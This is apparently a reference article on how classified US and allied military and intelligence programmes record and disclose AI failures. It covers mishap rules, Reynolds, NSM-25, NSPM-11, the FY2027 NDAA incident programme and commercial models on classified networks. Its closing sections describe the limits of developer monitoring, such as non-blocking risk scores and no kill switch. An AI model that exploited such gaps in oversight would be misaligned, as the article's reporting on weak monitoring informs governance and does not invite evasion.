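# Safety Reporting from Classified Military and Intelligence AI Programs

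## How secret programmes record accidents

Safety reporting from classified artificial intelligence (AI) programmes means recording, reviewing and disclosing failures in AI systems that armed forces and intelligence agencies run in secret. These organisations use AI to sort surveillance images, steer drones and pick out possible targets. When a system fails, officials have to decide who investigates, who reads the result, and whether to tell a foreign government whose people or forces the failure may have affected. The United States publishes more of its rules than other states do, so American practice is the best documented. It developed most of that practice for aircraft, ships and ammunition, well before AI.

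An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or did something its operators had not approved. For example, a drone might fire on an ambulance that its recognition software mistook for an armed truck. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. This would happen if the software made the same error but the operator noticed the ambulance's markings and cancelled the strike. A classified programme is work whose details officials may lawfully share only with people who have security clearance and need the information. The drone project would be one if, for instance, only such people could learn how often its software mistakes one vehicle for another.

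The meaning of "incident" varies between fields. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared reporting systems in nine civilian industries and treated a near miss as one kind of incident. It found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The US military uses the term "mishap", which has a narrower meaning.

### How the US military grades an accident

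The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011, amended 2019) defines a mishap as an unplanned event that damages the department's property, injures its personnel or makes them ill, or harms other people or their property through the department's activities. Staff first determine whether the event caused death, injury, illness or property damage, and whether anyone intended that outcome. Only unintended harm counts as a mishap. If there was no harm, the procedure ends, and staff are to consider treating the event as a near miss under their own service's guidance.

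This first step matters a good deal for AI. The cancelled strike on the ambulance hurt nobody and broke nothing, so it is not a mishap. Each service must have a procedure for collecting such events, but the department lets each service design its own. The completed strike is also hard to classify, because the operator meant to hit the vehicle but misidentified it. The rule expressly covers this kind of mistake as friendly fire when the victims are US or friendly personnel, but local civilians in an ambulance would fall outside that definition.

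Staff next check a list of 21 exemptions, which include damage by enemy action, serious accidents to nuclear weapons, and intended or expected damage to the department's own equipment during authorised testing. The testing exemption could cover the loss of an experimental drone if the testers had expected to lose some. They then assign a category. The six minimum categories are aviation, weapons, space, motor vehicles, ground and afloat. None is for software, so staff record an AI failure under the machine it was steering. The services must also record human error in a common format, but the minimum data include no matching entry for software errors.

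Last comes the class, which depends on cost and injury. The Naval Safety Command, the US Navy's accident-prevention body, publishes the current limits, which took effect on 1 October 2019:

| Class | Property damage | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2,500,000 or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to under $2,500,000 | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital as inpatients |
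| C | $60,000 to under $600,000 | Non-fatal injury that costs time at work beyond the day or shift |
| D | $25,000 to under $60,000 | Other recordable injury or illness |
| E | Any damage below the Class D limit | Any other injury |

The loss of an uncrewed aircraft weighing less than 1,320 pounds is a Class A mishap only if the cost or injury reaches the Class A limit. A cheap drone that flies off on its own and crashes in a field may therefore rank low, even if its software behaved alarmingly.

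A mishap's class determines how much attention it gets. The services must investigate every Class A, B and C mishap, and Class D mishaps that are work-related. They also report Class A mishaps to the Pentagon's central safety office within 45 days. Counts by class make up much of what the public learns. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* (2026) used data from the services to count 54 Class A aviation mishaps in 2024, the most since 2018, and 39 in 2025. Such counts show the trend in costly accidents, but not how often an automated system went wrong without causing costly damage.

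### Two inquiries into one accident

A serious mishap usually leads to two separate inquiries. The safety investigation is meant only to prevent a repeat, while the legal investigation collects evidence for lawsuits, compensation claims, discipline and public disclosure. The Department of Defense requires a legal investigation after most on-duty Class A mishaps. It also requires one when somebody expects litigation or disciplinary action, when public interest is likely to be high, or when the military has lost an aircraft or space vehicle. Friendly fire incidents always lead to both a safety and a legal investigation.

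Keeping safety investigations separate from legal ones encourages witnesses to be candid. A mechanic who forgot to tighten a bolt has reason to keep quiet in front of someone who could end his career. Safety investigators may therefore promise a witness confidentiality, but only where they need it to get honest answers, and they must make the promise explicitly and document it. What the witness then tells them is privileged, as are the investigators' own analysis and conclusions about the cause. Nobody may use this material to discipline staff or decide liability, and the department will not release it under the Freedom of Information Act, the main US law on public access to records. People who work on the safety investigation may not take part in the legal one, but they do hand over facts and physical evidence. If they find that a crime contributed to the accident, they must suspend work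 and notify the criminal investigators.

Wei and Heim found the same tension between learning and accountability in civilian reporting. A single system could in theory serve both, but they rarely saw one that did, because people who fear a fine do not report. They propose several systems with one purpose each, which is close to what the US military does. Under this arrangement, outsiders may get the facts from the legal investigation, but the experts' judgement of what went wrong stays inside the safety system.

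### Who may read the report when the system is secret

Secret military programmes must still record accidents. The mishap rule, which long predates rules written specifically for AI in defence and intelligence, applies to every part of the department, and none of its 21 exemptions is based on classification. Classification does restrict who may read a report, in addition to the limits that the safety privilege puts on how readers may use it. A service's safety centre can lift the privilege by removing the date, the place, names and anything else that identifies the mishap. The rule acknowledges that some events are too distinctive for this to work, and a failure in a one-of-a-kind secret system would probably be among them. Even a report without privileged material could remain classified.

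Five kinds of reader might want the report: the programme itself, oversight bodies, the public, allies and rival states.

The programme's own staff need the accident record to fix the fault. The services must pass lessons to other units with similar equipment, and contractors may see privileged material after signing a non-disclosure agreement, though normally not confidential witness statements. Disclosure to these readers does the least harm because they already know the secret, but each extra reader could leak it. If too little is shared, staff on two secret projects that rely on the same image-recognition model may never learn of each other's failures.

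An oversight body is an inspector general, legislative committee or board entitled to review secret activities from outside the programme. It needs the accident report because managers tend to judge their own projects leniently. An older edition of the mishap rule, quoted by the standards seller GlobalSpec, preserved the right of the department's Inspector General to see all records. Congress has less access. Under a 1989 agreement, the chair and senior minority member of each armed services committee may personally request a briefing and read the relevant parts of a privileged report there, but may not share it with other members or staff. Giving oversight bodies these reports risks leaks, political use of the findings, and more cautious writing by investigators who expect a hostile reader.

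The public pays for these systems, some of which operate above people's homes, and injured people and bereaved families need evidence to claim compensation. The department may release the findings of safety reports on mishaps more than 30 years old if doing so would not harm national defence or the safety privilege. Publishing findings earlier can reveal sensitive information to foreign intelligence services.

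Allies often operate the same equipment, so a fault found by one air force may also affect another. The US services may exchange privileged safety information with partner militaries about similar aircraft or systems, on condition that the partner protects it and offers the same in return. When an accident involves another country's forces, the two sides set up one combined safety board, and US investigators may not promise confidentiality if the partner cannot honour it. A partner could leak the report or draw unwelcome conclusions about American equipment. Separate rules govern the release of classified information to foreign governments.

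The mishap rule's provisions on foreign sharing cover only allies and partners, so it has no channel for rival states. Yet a rival may need the information most urgently. If faulty software takes an armed drone across a border, commanders on the other side may have minutes to judge whether an attack has begun. A warning could prevent retaliation, but it would also confirm that the system exists and reveal one way it fails, and the recipients might not believe it.

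### United States v. Reynolds

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) largely determines how far the American government may go in refusing an accident report to the public, and even to a judge. On 6 October 1948, a B-29 bomber on a flight to test secret electronic equipment crashed at Waycross, Georgia, after an engine caught fire. The crash killed six of the nine crew and three of the four civilian observers. The observers' widows sued under the Tort Claims Act, which makes the federal government liable for negligence much as a private person would be. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

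The Air Force at first relied on a regulation that kept accident reports within the chain of command. The trial judge rejected this, holding that the Tort Claims Act had waived any such privilege. The Secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, then formally claimed that the aircraft had been on "a highly secret mission". The Air Force's chief lawyer, Reginald Harmon, swore that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered instead to let the three survivors reread their earlier statements and testify about anything that was not classified.

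The judge ordered the government to let him read the documents and decide for himself whether they could be withheld. The government refused and, according to the ABA Journal's *March 9, 1953*, argued that only it could decide what to withhold as a state secret. The judge therefore treated negligence as proven and awarded damages, and the court of appeals agreed.

The Supreme Court reversed. It held that the head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter, and that a court must then decide whether the claim fits the circumstances. If the court finds from the circumstances a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets, it should accept the claim without reading the document, even in private. The more a litigant needs the evidence, the harder the court should probe the claim, but no need outweighs a genuine military secret.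 The justices thought the widows' need was weak. Nothing suggested that the electronic equipment had caused the crash, so the surviving crew could supply the essential facts. The case went back to the trial court, and the families settled for 75 per cent of the original award.

Nobody outside the government checked the claim against the accident report for almost half a century. In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, learned online that the Air Force had declassified its old accident records, and she ordered the report. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, it mentioned "secret electronic gear" without details and otherwise described negligence. The investigators had blamed the base commander, the mechanics and the crew. Those findings undercut the Supreme Court's reasoning about need, since the three surviving crew members might well have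 known nothing about mistakes made on the ground.

The families argued that the sworn statements of 1950 had been false. In June 2003 the Supreme Court refused to reopen the case. The families then sued for the difference between the settlement and the original award, alleging fraud upon the court, and lost in the district court and on appeal. Judge Aldisert (2005), writing for the appeals court in *Herring v. United States*, held that they had to show intentional fraud by an officer of the court, directed at the court itself, that had deceived it. Because they alleged perjury, they also had to show that the statements had no truthful interpretation. Aldisert held that one could reasonably read the Air Force's claim as covering the workings of the B-29 as well as the test equipment, and that on that reading it was not false.

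Aldisert added that the report's details about the equipment and the mission also favoured the government. The report named the squadron that ran the project and disclosed that it required an aircraft able to drop bombs and to fly at 20,000 feet or above. Judges fifty years later, he wrote, could hardly determine which apparently trivial details would have interested a Soviet spy. The argument has force, since intelligence analysts do assemble secrets from scraps. It also has no obvious limit, because almost any accident report on a secret aircraft contains such scraps, and an agency could use it to hide its own mistakes. The families petitioned the Supreme Court again in December 2005, the Department of Justice opposed them in *Herring v. United States*, and the Court declined to hear the case. Aldisert had decided only whether what the Air Force swore could be read as honest, a narrower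 question than whether the report had needed protection.

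## United States rules for recording AI incidents in defence and intelligence

The United States has no general system for recording military or civilian AI failures. The law firm Wiley (2026) noted in a briefing for contractors, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents or vulnerabilities when the House of Representatives began work on one in May. Military and intelligence staff therefore have to fit AI failures into rules written for accidents, cyberattacks, weapons approvals or unlawful spying. Rules specific to AI existed from October 2024 until President Trump withdrew them in June 2026.

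### How existing rules treat a cancelled strike

Suppose the software that mistook the ambulance for an armed truck belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a Pentagon agency that analyses satellite and aerial images. The software sends the wrong label over a classified network to a drone crew, whose operator cancels the strike in time. The crew would report the near miss through their service's procedure. Their safety office can change the crew's training, but it cannot alter another agency's software and may never learn why the software made the mistake.

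Network defenders might also notice the event. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on cyber incidents sorts suspicious events into numbered categories. If an intruder had tampered with the software, the unit would have to report an incident up the chain towards US Cyber Command. A malfunction without an intruder goes into a category called "explained anomaly", along with false alarms, and the cyber inquiry ends there.

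The software's managers would probably treat the wrong label as a defect to fix, and they may now have better records to work from. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code. An investigator could use these records to find out which tool produced a faulty line. However, the instruction governs how teams write software and does not oblige anyone to report what the software later gets wrong.

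If the operator had fired, more people would have learned of the error. Pentagon policy requires commanders to report any incident when there is credible information that it may have violated the law of war, and an attack on an ambulance would qualify. Military lawyers, and possibly criminal investigators, would examine what the crew knew and whether their belief was reasonable. A crew that reasonably trusted a wrong label may have broken no law, so the inquiry could close before anyone asked how often the software makes that mistake.

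### Reporting by intelligence agencies

The agency that runs the software has further duties because it belongs to both the intelligence community and the Pentagon. Presidents and Congress created most of these duties after congressional investigators found in the 1970s that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans. The rules mainly address abuse, so some are poorly suited to malfunctions in which nobody broke the law.

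| Route | Trigger | Recipients | Lawful malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionable intelligence activity | Reason to believe that an activity broke a law, presidential order or applicable policy | The Pentagon's intelligence oversight official, then the Intelligence Oversight Board | Does not fit |
| Significant or highly sensitive matter | An event that could damage the agencies' reputation or cast doubt on the propriety of their work | The same, but immediately | Fits if the consequences are embarrassing enough |
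| Urgent concern | A serious problem, abuse, violation or deficiency in an intelligence activity | An inspector general, the agency's head, then the congressional intelligence committees | Fits if an employee complains |
| Duty to inform Congress | Intelligence activities generally, including any significant intelligence failure | The congressional intelligence committees | Fits if the agency judges it significant |

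The Pentagon's Directive 5148.13 (2017) governs the first two routes for defence intelligence units. Analysts who used the recognition software for a purpose its approval did not cover breached policy and must report a questionable activity, but if they followed every rule and the software erred, they have nothing to report under that heading. Serious cases go to the Intelligence Oversight Board. The Board has up to five members from outside government, whom the president picks from his Intelligence Advisory Board, and it tells him about possibly unlawful activities that the responsible officials are not adequately addressing. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and other agencies outside the Pentagon report to the Board under a separate executive order, which also concerns unlawful activity.

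A matter can be "significant or highly sensitive" without any breach of the rules. The directive's examples include likely press coverage, congressional inquiries and effects on foreign relations or foreign partners. A mistaken strike on an ambulance in an allied country would qualify, but the cancelled strike probably would not. This test measures the likely trouble for the intelligence agencies, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a fault is, because a model could be unreliable in an obscure but important task for years without embarrassing anyone.

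Inspectors general have wider powers and can audit a programme's reliability without suspecting illegality. An employee can also bring them an "urgent concern", a category that includes serious deficiencies in how an agency runs an intelligence activity. The Intelligence Community's Inspector General has 14 days to decide whether such a complaint is credible. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, then has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. This complaint process depends on an employee who knows about the fault, thinks it is serious and is willing to report it.

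The duty to inform Congress is the rule that best fits a malfunction. The National Security Act requires agencies to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about any "significant intelligence failure", whether or not it broke the law. The agency decides what counts as significant and may withhold detail to protect its sources and methods. A single wrong label would not be reported, but the committees would have a strong claim to be told if the agency discovered that its software had mislabelled vehicles for a year and that analysts had relied on the results. For the most sensitive military programmes, known as special access programmes, the Secretary of Defense may restrict some information to the leaders of the defence committees.

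### The 2024 framework

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, set President Biden's AI policy for defence and intelligence. A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, set out the detailed rules for AI in national security systems, which are the computer systems that agencies use for intelligence, military command and similar work.

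The framework banned nine uses. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. They could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They also had to warn readers when an intelligence report was based solely on AI output.

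The framework also classed a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output served as a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to matters such as national security, human rights or safety. It presumed that certain activities met this test, including classifying a person as a suspected terrorist in ways that affect their liberty and using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence analysis. Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to assess its risks, test it in realistic conditions and train its operators. Where practicable, reviewers who had not helped to build the system also had to evaluate it.

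Each agency had to send the president's national security adviser a list of its high-impact uses every year. An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the safeguard would itself increase risk or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to justify each waiver in writing and report it to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. Departments were to publish the number of waivers each year, but not the reasons for them.

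The duties concerning failures were looser. Agencies had to maintain a way for operators to report unsafe, anomalous, inappropriate or prohibited uses. Oversight officials were expected to report misuse to their agency's leaders and, where applicable, to the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the national security adviser. For "AI incidents", a term it did not define, the framework mentioned only documentation. It listed all the oversight tasks as ones that agencies "should" consider assigning. It did require an annual report on oversight, as unclassified and public as the law and secrecy rules allowed, but that report had to cover the officials' activities, not each incident.

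Under these rules, the agency that owned the recognition software would probably have had to list it as high-impact, because crews could attack people based on its labels. The operator could have reported the wrong label, and an oversight official might have documented it. The report may not have gone further, because the software malfunctioned and nobody misused it. The rules would have applied only if the software did not count as part of a weapon, because the framework left autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09.

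### The June 2026 replacement

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly covers the framework, which was written to carry out NSM-25, though the new memorandum does not name it. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House said the Biden memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single suppliers. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

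The new memorandum still provides for oversight. It requires agencies to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable, and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. It also orders a new policy on AI in national security systems, with "implementation and reporting requirements", within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The policy must be as consistent as is appropriate with the government's rules for civilian AI. A classified annex was due on the same day. No replacement policy appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether agencies must now report AI failures, or to whom. The withdrawal of the old rules took effect immediately, leaving at least a temporary gap.

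The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from degraded performance or data loss in AI systems, including technical malfunctions and attacks. None of its public provisions uses the term, so the definition may be meant for the classified annex or the forthcoming policy. It would cover software that suddenly began to mislabel vehicles, but may not cover software that had always mislabelled a few.

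### Directive 3000.09 and the January 2026 strategy

The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and told it to review the directive every year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. The latest public version still appears to be the one from January 2023.

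DoD Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless an exception applies, a panel of three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and another panel of three must approve it again before the services field it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

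The directive requires designers and testers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. Failures include software errors, human mistakes and enemy interference. If an unintended engagement happens anyway, the accident and law-of-war rules apply. A substantial change to an approved weapon's software or mission can also require a new review.

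These rules would help little in the ambulance case. The drone attacks only targets that an operator has chosen, so it counts as semi-autonomous and would normally skip the senior review. The recognition software only advises the operator and may not count as part of a weapon at all. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a wider disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the existing definitions. Under a requirement that runs until 2029, Congress receives an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but it has no regular source of information about how they fail.

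The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy prioritized speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and set up a group that could waive requirements not set by statute. He argued that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not quite do what their users intend. Near-miss reporting rests largely on department policy, so in principle the group could waive parts of it. Fast adoption makes incident records more valuable, because testers have less time to find faults before a model reaches its users.

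The Pentagon planned a central repository of AI incidents from which developers could learn, as described in the responsible AI toolkit that its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office released in November 2023. The office may never have built the repository, and no department-wide reporting system had grown out of it by June 2026, when Wiley found no such federal programme.

### The House proposal for fiscal 2027

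The annual defence policy bill would create one by statute. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains the text that its subcommittee on cyber and innovation published in May 2026. Section 1501 would require the Secretary of Defense to run a single programme for reporting, tracking, analysing and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development and testing through to operation. A "covered AI incident" is an event in which an AI system:

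- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- materially degrades mission performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions; or
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

The last clause covers near misses, so this definition would count the cancelled strike as an incident. It has no minimum cost or injury and does not exempt tests. A cheap drone that left its approved area during a trial and landed undamaged in a field would qualify, although it would not under the mishap rule.

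A "covered AI vulnerability" is an exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could materially affect a mission, compromise the system, create a safety risk or lead to unintended behaviour. This definition is so wide that, read literally, it might require a report on every large language model in the department. These models are prone to stating falsehoods with confidence, which is a systemic issue that could affect almost any mission.

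The secretary would have to ensure prompt reporting of all incidents and vulnerabilities to one designated official. The official would sort them by whether they need a response from the whole department, the programme or the local unit. For the first two groups, the official would coordinate measures such as repairs, retesting or limits on use. A department-wide response would also require a written plan, and proof that any fixes were in place before the system continued operating. The programme would have to include a way to obtain logs, system data and information about the model. In the ambulance case, the official could therefore combine the drone crew's account with the imagery agency's records, something the existing rules do not ensure.

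The official would work for the Secretary of Defense and so would not be an oversight body. Each year from 2027 to 2031, the defence committees in Congress, but not the intelligence committees, would receive a report on the number and categories of reports received, the main trends and the corrective action. The programme covers AI "within the Department of Defense", which would ordinarily include the department's own intelligence agencies but not the CIA. The section does not provide for telling foreign governments.

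#### Protection for people who report

Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith through a protected channel. The department could not punish them or take action against their contracts "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley warned contractors that this might protect them less than they hoped. If a company reported that its software confuses ambulances with trucks, the department could not cancel the contract because of the report, but it could presumably cancel it because of the defect. The text calls for "non-punitive reporting" in general terms, but it does not give reports the legal privilege that protects witness statements in a safety investigation.

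Wiley also objected that the definitions are extremely broad and cover "harms" that the bill does not define. It said companies might hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if every weakness became reportable. These are one law firm's warnings to its clients, not a formal industry position. The complaint about vulnerabilities seems well founded. The complaint about incidents is weaker, because a narrower definition could easily exclude the near misses that are scattered or lost under existing rules. Congress could answer much of the criticism by setting a severity threshold for vulnerabilities while keeping the incident definition broad.

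#### Secret incidents

The text deals with secrecy only briefly. The secretary must establish procedures to protect classified information "submitted through the protected disclosure process". That phrase may not cover the reports the secretary must require from the department's own staff. The text does not exempt special access programmes, so on paper they would have to report like any other. In practice, the official would need clearance for each programme, and could not warn a second secret project about a fault without revealing something about the first. The annual report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, where incidents from secret programmes would probably appear. A published total that included them could still give the public some idea of how often secret systems fail.

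#### Progress through Congress

The House Armed Services Committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The full House passed it by 219 to 206 on 22 July, and MeriTalk listed the AI reporting programme among the bill's provisions. The Senate has its own bill, S. 4784, which the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) tracks alongside the House bill. An attempt to open debate on the Senate bill failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action against Iran and the overall level of spending, neither of which concerns the AI programme.

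Congress had not yet agreed a joint text by 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats had by then won control of both chambers from January, which made the outcome harder to predict. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, told Defense Daily (*Kaine*) that he expected the bill and the defence budget to "get resolved at the same time". If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take office on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the programme will need a new bill.

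Section 1512 of the subcommittee's text would promote fast deployment by writing into law the 30-day target for deploying new AI models for the Pentagon's shared AI platforms. Section 1513 would tighten oversight by extending the policy on autonomous weapons to software that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force, which would clearly include the recognition software. It would also require rules on auditing such systems and tracing their decisions. At least twice a year until the end of 2032, the department would report to Congress on which of the reviewed systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

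### Britain, China, Russia and Israel

Britain's Ministry of Defence put its requirements for AI into one directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Joint Service Publication 936, or JSP 936), published in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, from office software to weapons, and applies from planning through use to disposal. The main parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and projects with greater ethical risks need approval at higher levels. The ambulance software would fall under the directive whether it counted as a weapon or an advisory tool, which avoids the American problem of deciding which rule applies.

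However, JSP 936 is mainly a guide to building and approving AI, and Britain still investigates accidents through its general safety system. The Defence Safety Authority, which is part of the Ministry of Defence but independent of the military chain of command, can convene formal inquiries into serious accidents. The ministry has published edited reports from these inquiries, including several on crashes of its Watchkeeper surveillance drone between 2014 and 2018. The Watchkeeper reports describe how the drone's automated systems and its crew contributed to each crash.

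Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, British intelligence agencies must report "relevant errors" in their use of surveillance powers to an independent commissioner. An agency could have to report an error if an AI tool caused it to intercept the wrong person's messages, but generally not if the tool misread lawfully collected messages, because the agency would have complied with the Act. Britain, like the United States, therefore has a reporting gap for intelligence software failures that don't involve breaking a rule.

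Much less is public about China and Russia. A position paper on military AI that China submitted to a United Nations weapons conference in December 2021 sets out principles for states, including human control and restraint in military uses, but no procedure for recording accidents. Chinese law treats the activities of the armed forces as a category of state secret. Russia's Ministry of Defence adopted a concept for developing and using AI weapons in 2022, which Russian diplomats have described in general terms at the same conference. Neither state appears to publish rules on how its forces record or investigate AI failures. Both may well have internal rules, since any army that operates complex equipment needs to know why it fails.

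Israel's military has a fact-finding body that examines exceptional incidents in combat and passes its findings to the Military Advocate General, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. In April 2024, four days after Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza, the military published its main findings and dismissed two officers. The victims included citizens of Britain, Australia, Poland and Canada, whose governments had demanded answers. The military attributed the strike to misidentification and breaches of procedure by its personnel. It has also said that it uses AI to help propose targets and that human analysts check the results, but it has not published a comparable account of an error by that software.

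## Commercial AI models on classified networks

The recognition software in the ambulance example belonged to the agency that ran it. The Pentagon also uses frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which companies such as OpenAI and Google build mainly for civilian customers. If one of these models fails on a classified network, the people who saw the failure usually work for the military and the people who could explain it work for the company, and secrecy rules limit what they may tell each other.

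Suppose an analyst asks a commercial model to describe some drone images, and the model calls an ambulance an armed truck. On an ordinary online service, the request would pass through computers the company controls, and the company could usually check its logs, look for similar errors and correct the model for all its customers. On a classified network, the request and the answer stay on computers approved for secret data, and the government holds the logs unless the contract provides otherwise. The analyst or a colleague has to notice the error, and the company learns of it only if an official is authorised and willing to tell a cleared employee.

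An AI company employee who is warned of a fault in a model on a classified network may be unable to pass the warning on. The engineers who could trace the fault may not have security clearance. If a hospital uses nearly the same model, the company cannot warn it in a way that reveals what the military was doing.

### The contracts of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's Claude was, by public accounts, the first language model used on classified systems. According to Scientific American, it arrived in late 2024 on a platform run by the data company Palantir. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among its reported uses. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, according to Hürriyet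 Daily News' *Pentagon awards contracts to xAI, Google and OpenAI*, so the companies may have earned much less.

Much of what the public knows about these contracts comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. All four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and to forecast the risks of coming models. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on military missions and threats. A company might learn from the briefings where its model does badly, but The Intercept describes no clause that obliges the Pentagon to report failures. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own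 products. She prefers independent assessment, though on a classified network the assessors would also need clearances and access to the logs.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and later accounts add Oracle. The agreements permit "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are the department's security grades for cloud systems. Level 6 covers information up to secret, and Level 7 is generally understood to cover more sensitive material.

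The department did not publish the agreements. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said that one company's agreement calls for human oversight when the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Google's deal reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", according to Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*. Nvidia and Reflection make open models, which customers can run on their own computers without the developer's help, so these two companies may not see how their models behave unless their contracts provide for feedback.

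### What Anthropic and OpenAI could see

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out undisputed facts that describe monitoring in unusually precise detail. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a limited version, which recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic limited military use only by contract, and it could not enforce those limits technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

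Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court much the same in April, saying it had no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model, though the Pentagon could test models beforehand. In the ambulance example, a score might exist on the classified network, but it would rate the analyst's prompt, which was harmless. Neither the score nor the usage policy would show that the model's answer was wrong.

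OpenAI says it secured more access. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's alternative name for the Department of Defense, OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud and runs its own safety software there, including classifiers (programs that sort requests or answers into permitted and forbidden kinds). Engineers with clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says these arrangements let it verify independently that the military does not cross its red lines, which are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

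These arrangements could help an investigator, because company staff might be able to examine a failure on the network where it happened. But the software described on OpenAI's page is meant to catch forbidden uses, and an analyst is allowed to ask about a vehicle. OpenAI also says that Pentagon intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement, so this one would not cover the geospatial agency in the earlier example. The public has seen only part of the contract, and these details come from the company's own account of it.

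The contract language OpenAI published mentions "well-established safety and oversight protocols" but does not require either side to report incidents, though such a duty might appear elsewhere. The Intercept obtained an OpenAI amendment, dated 27 February 2026, in which the government had blacked out the entire section on "System Oversight". The released Google and xAI documents had no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks.

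### The dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for use in combat without human control and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier, though Anthropic said publicly that it would prefer to keep serving the department with both restrictions in place.

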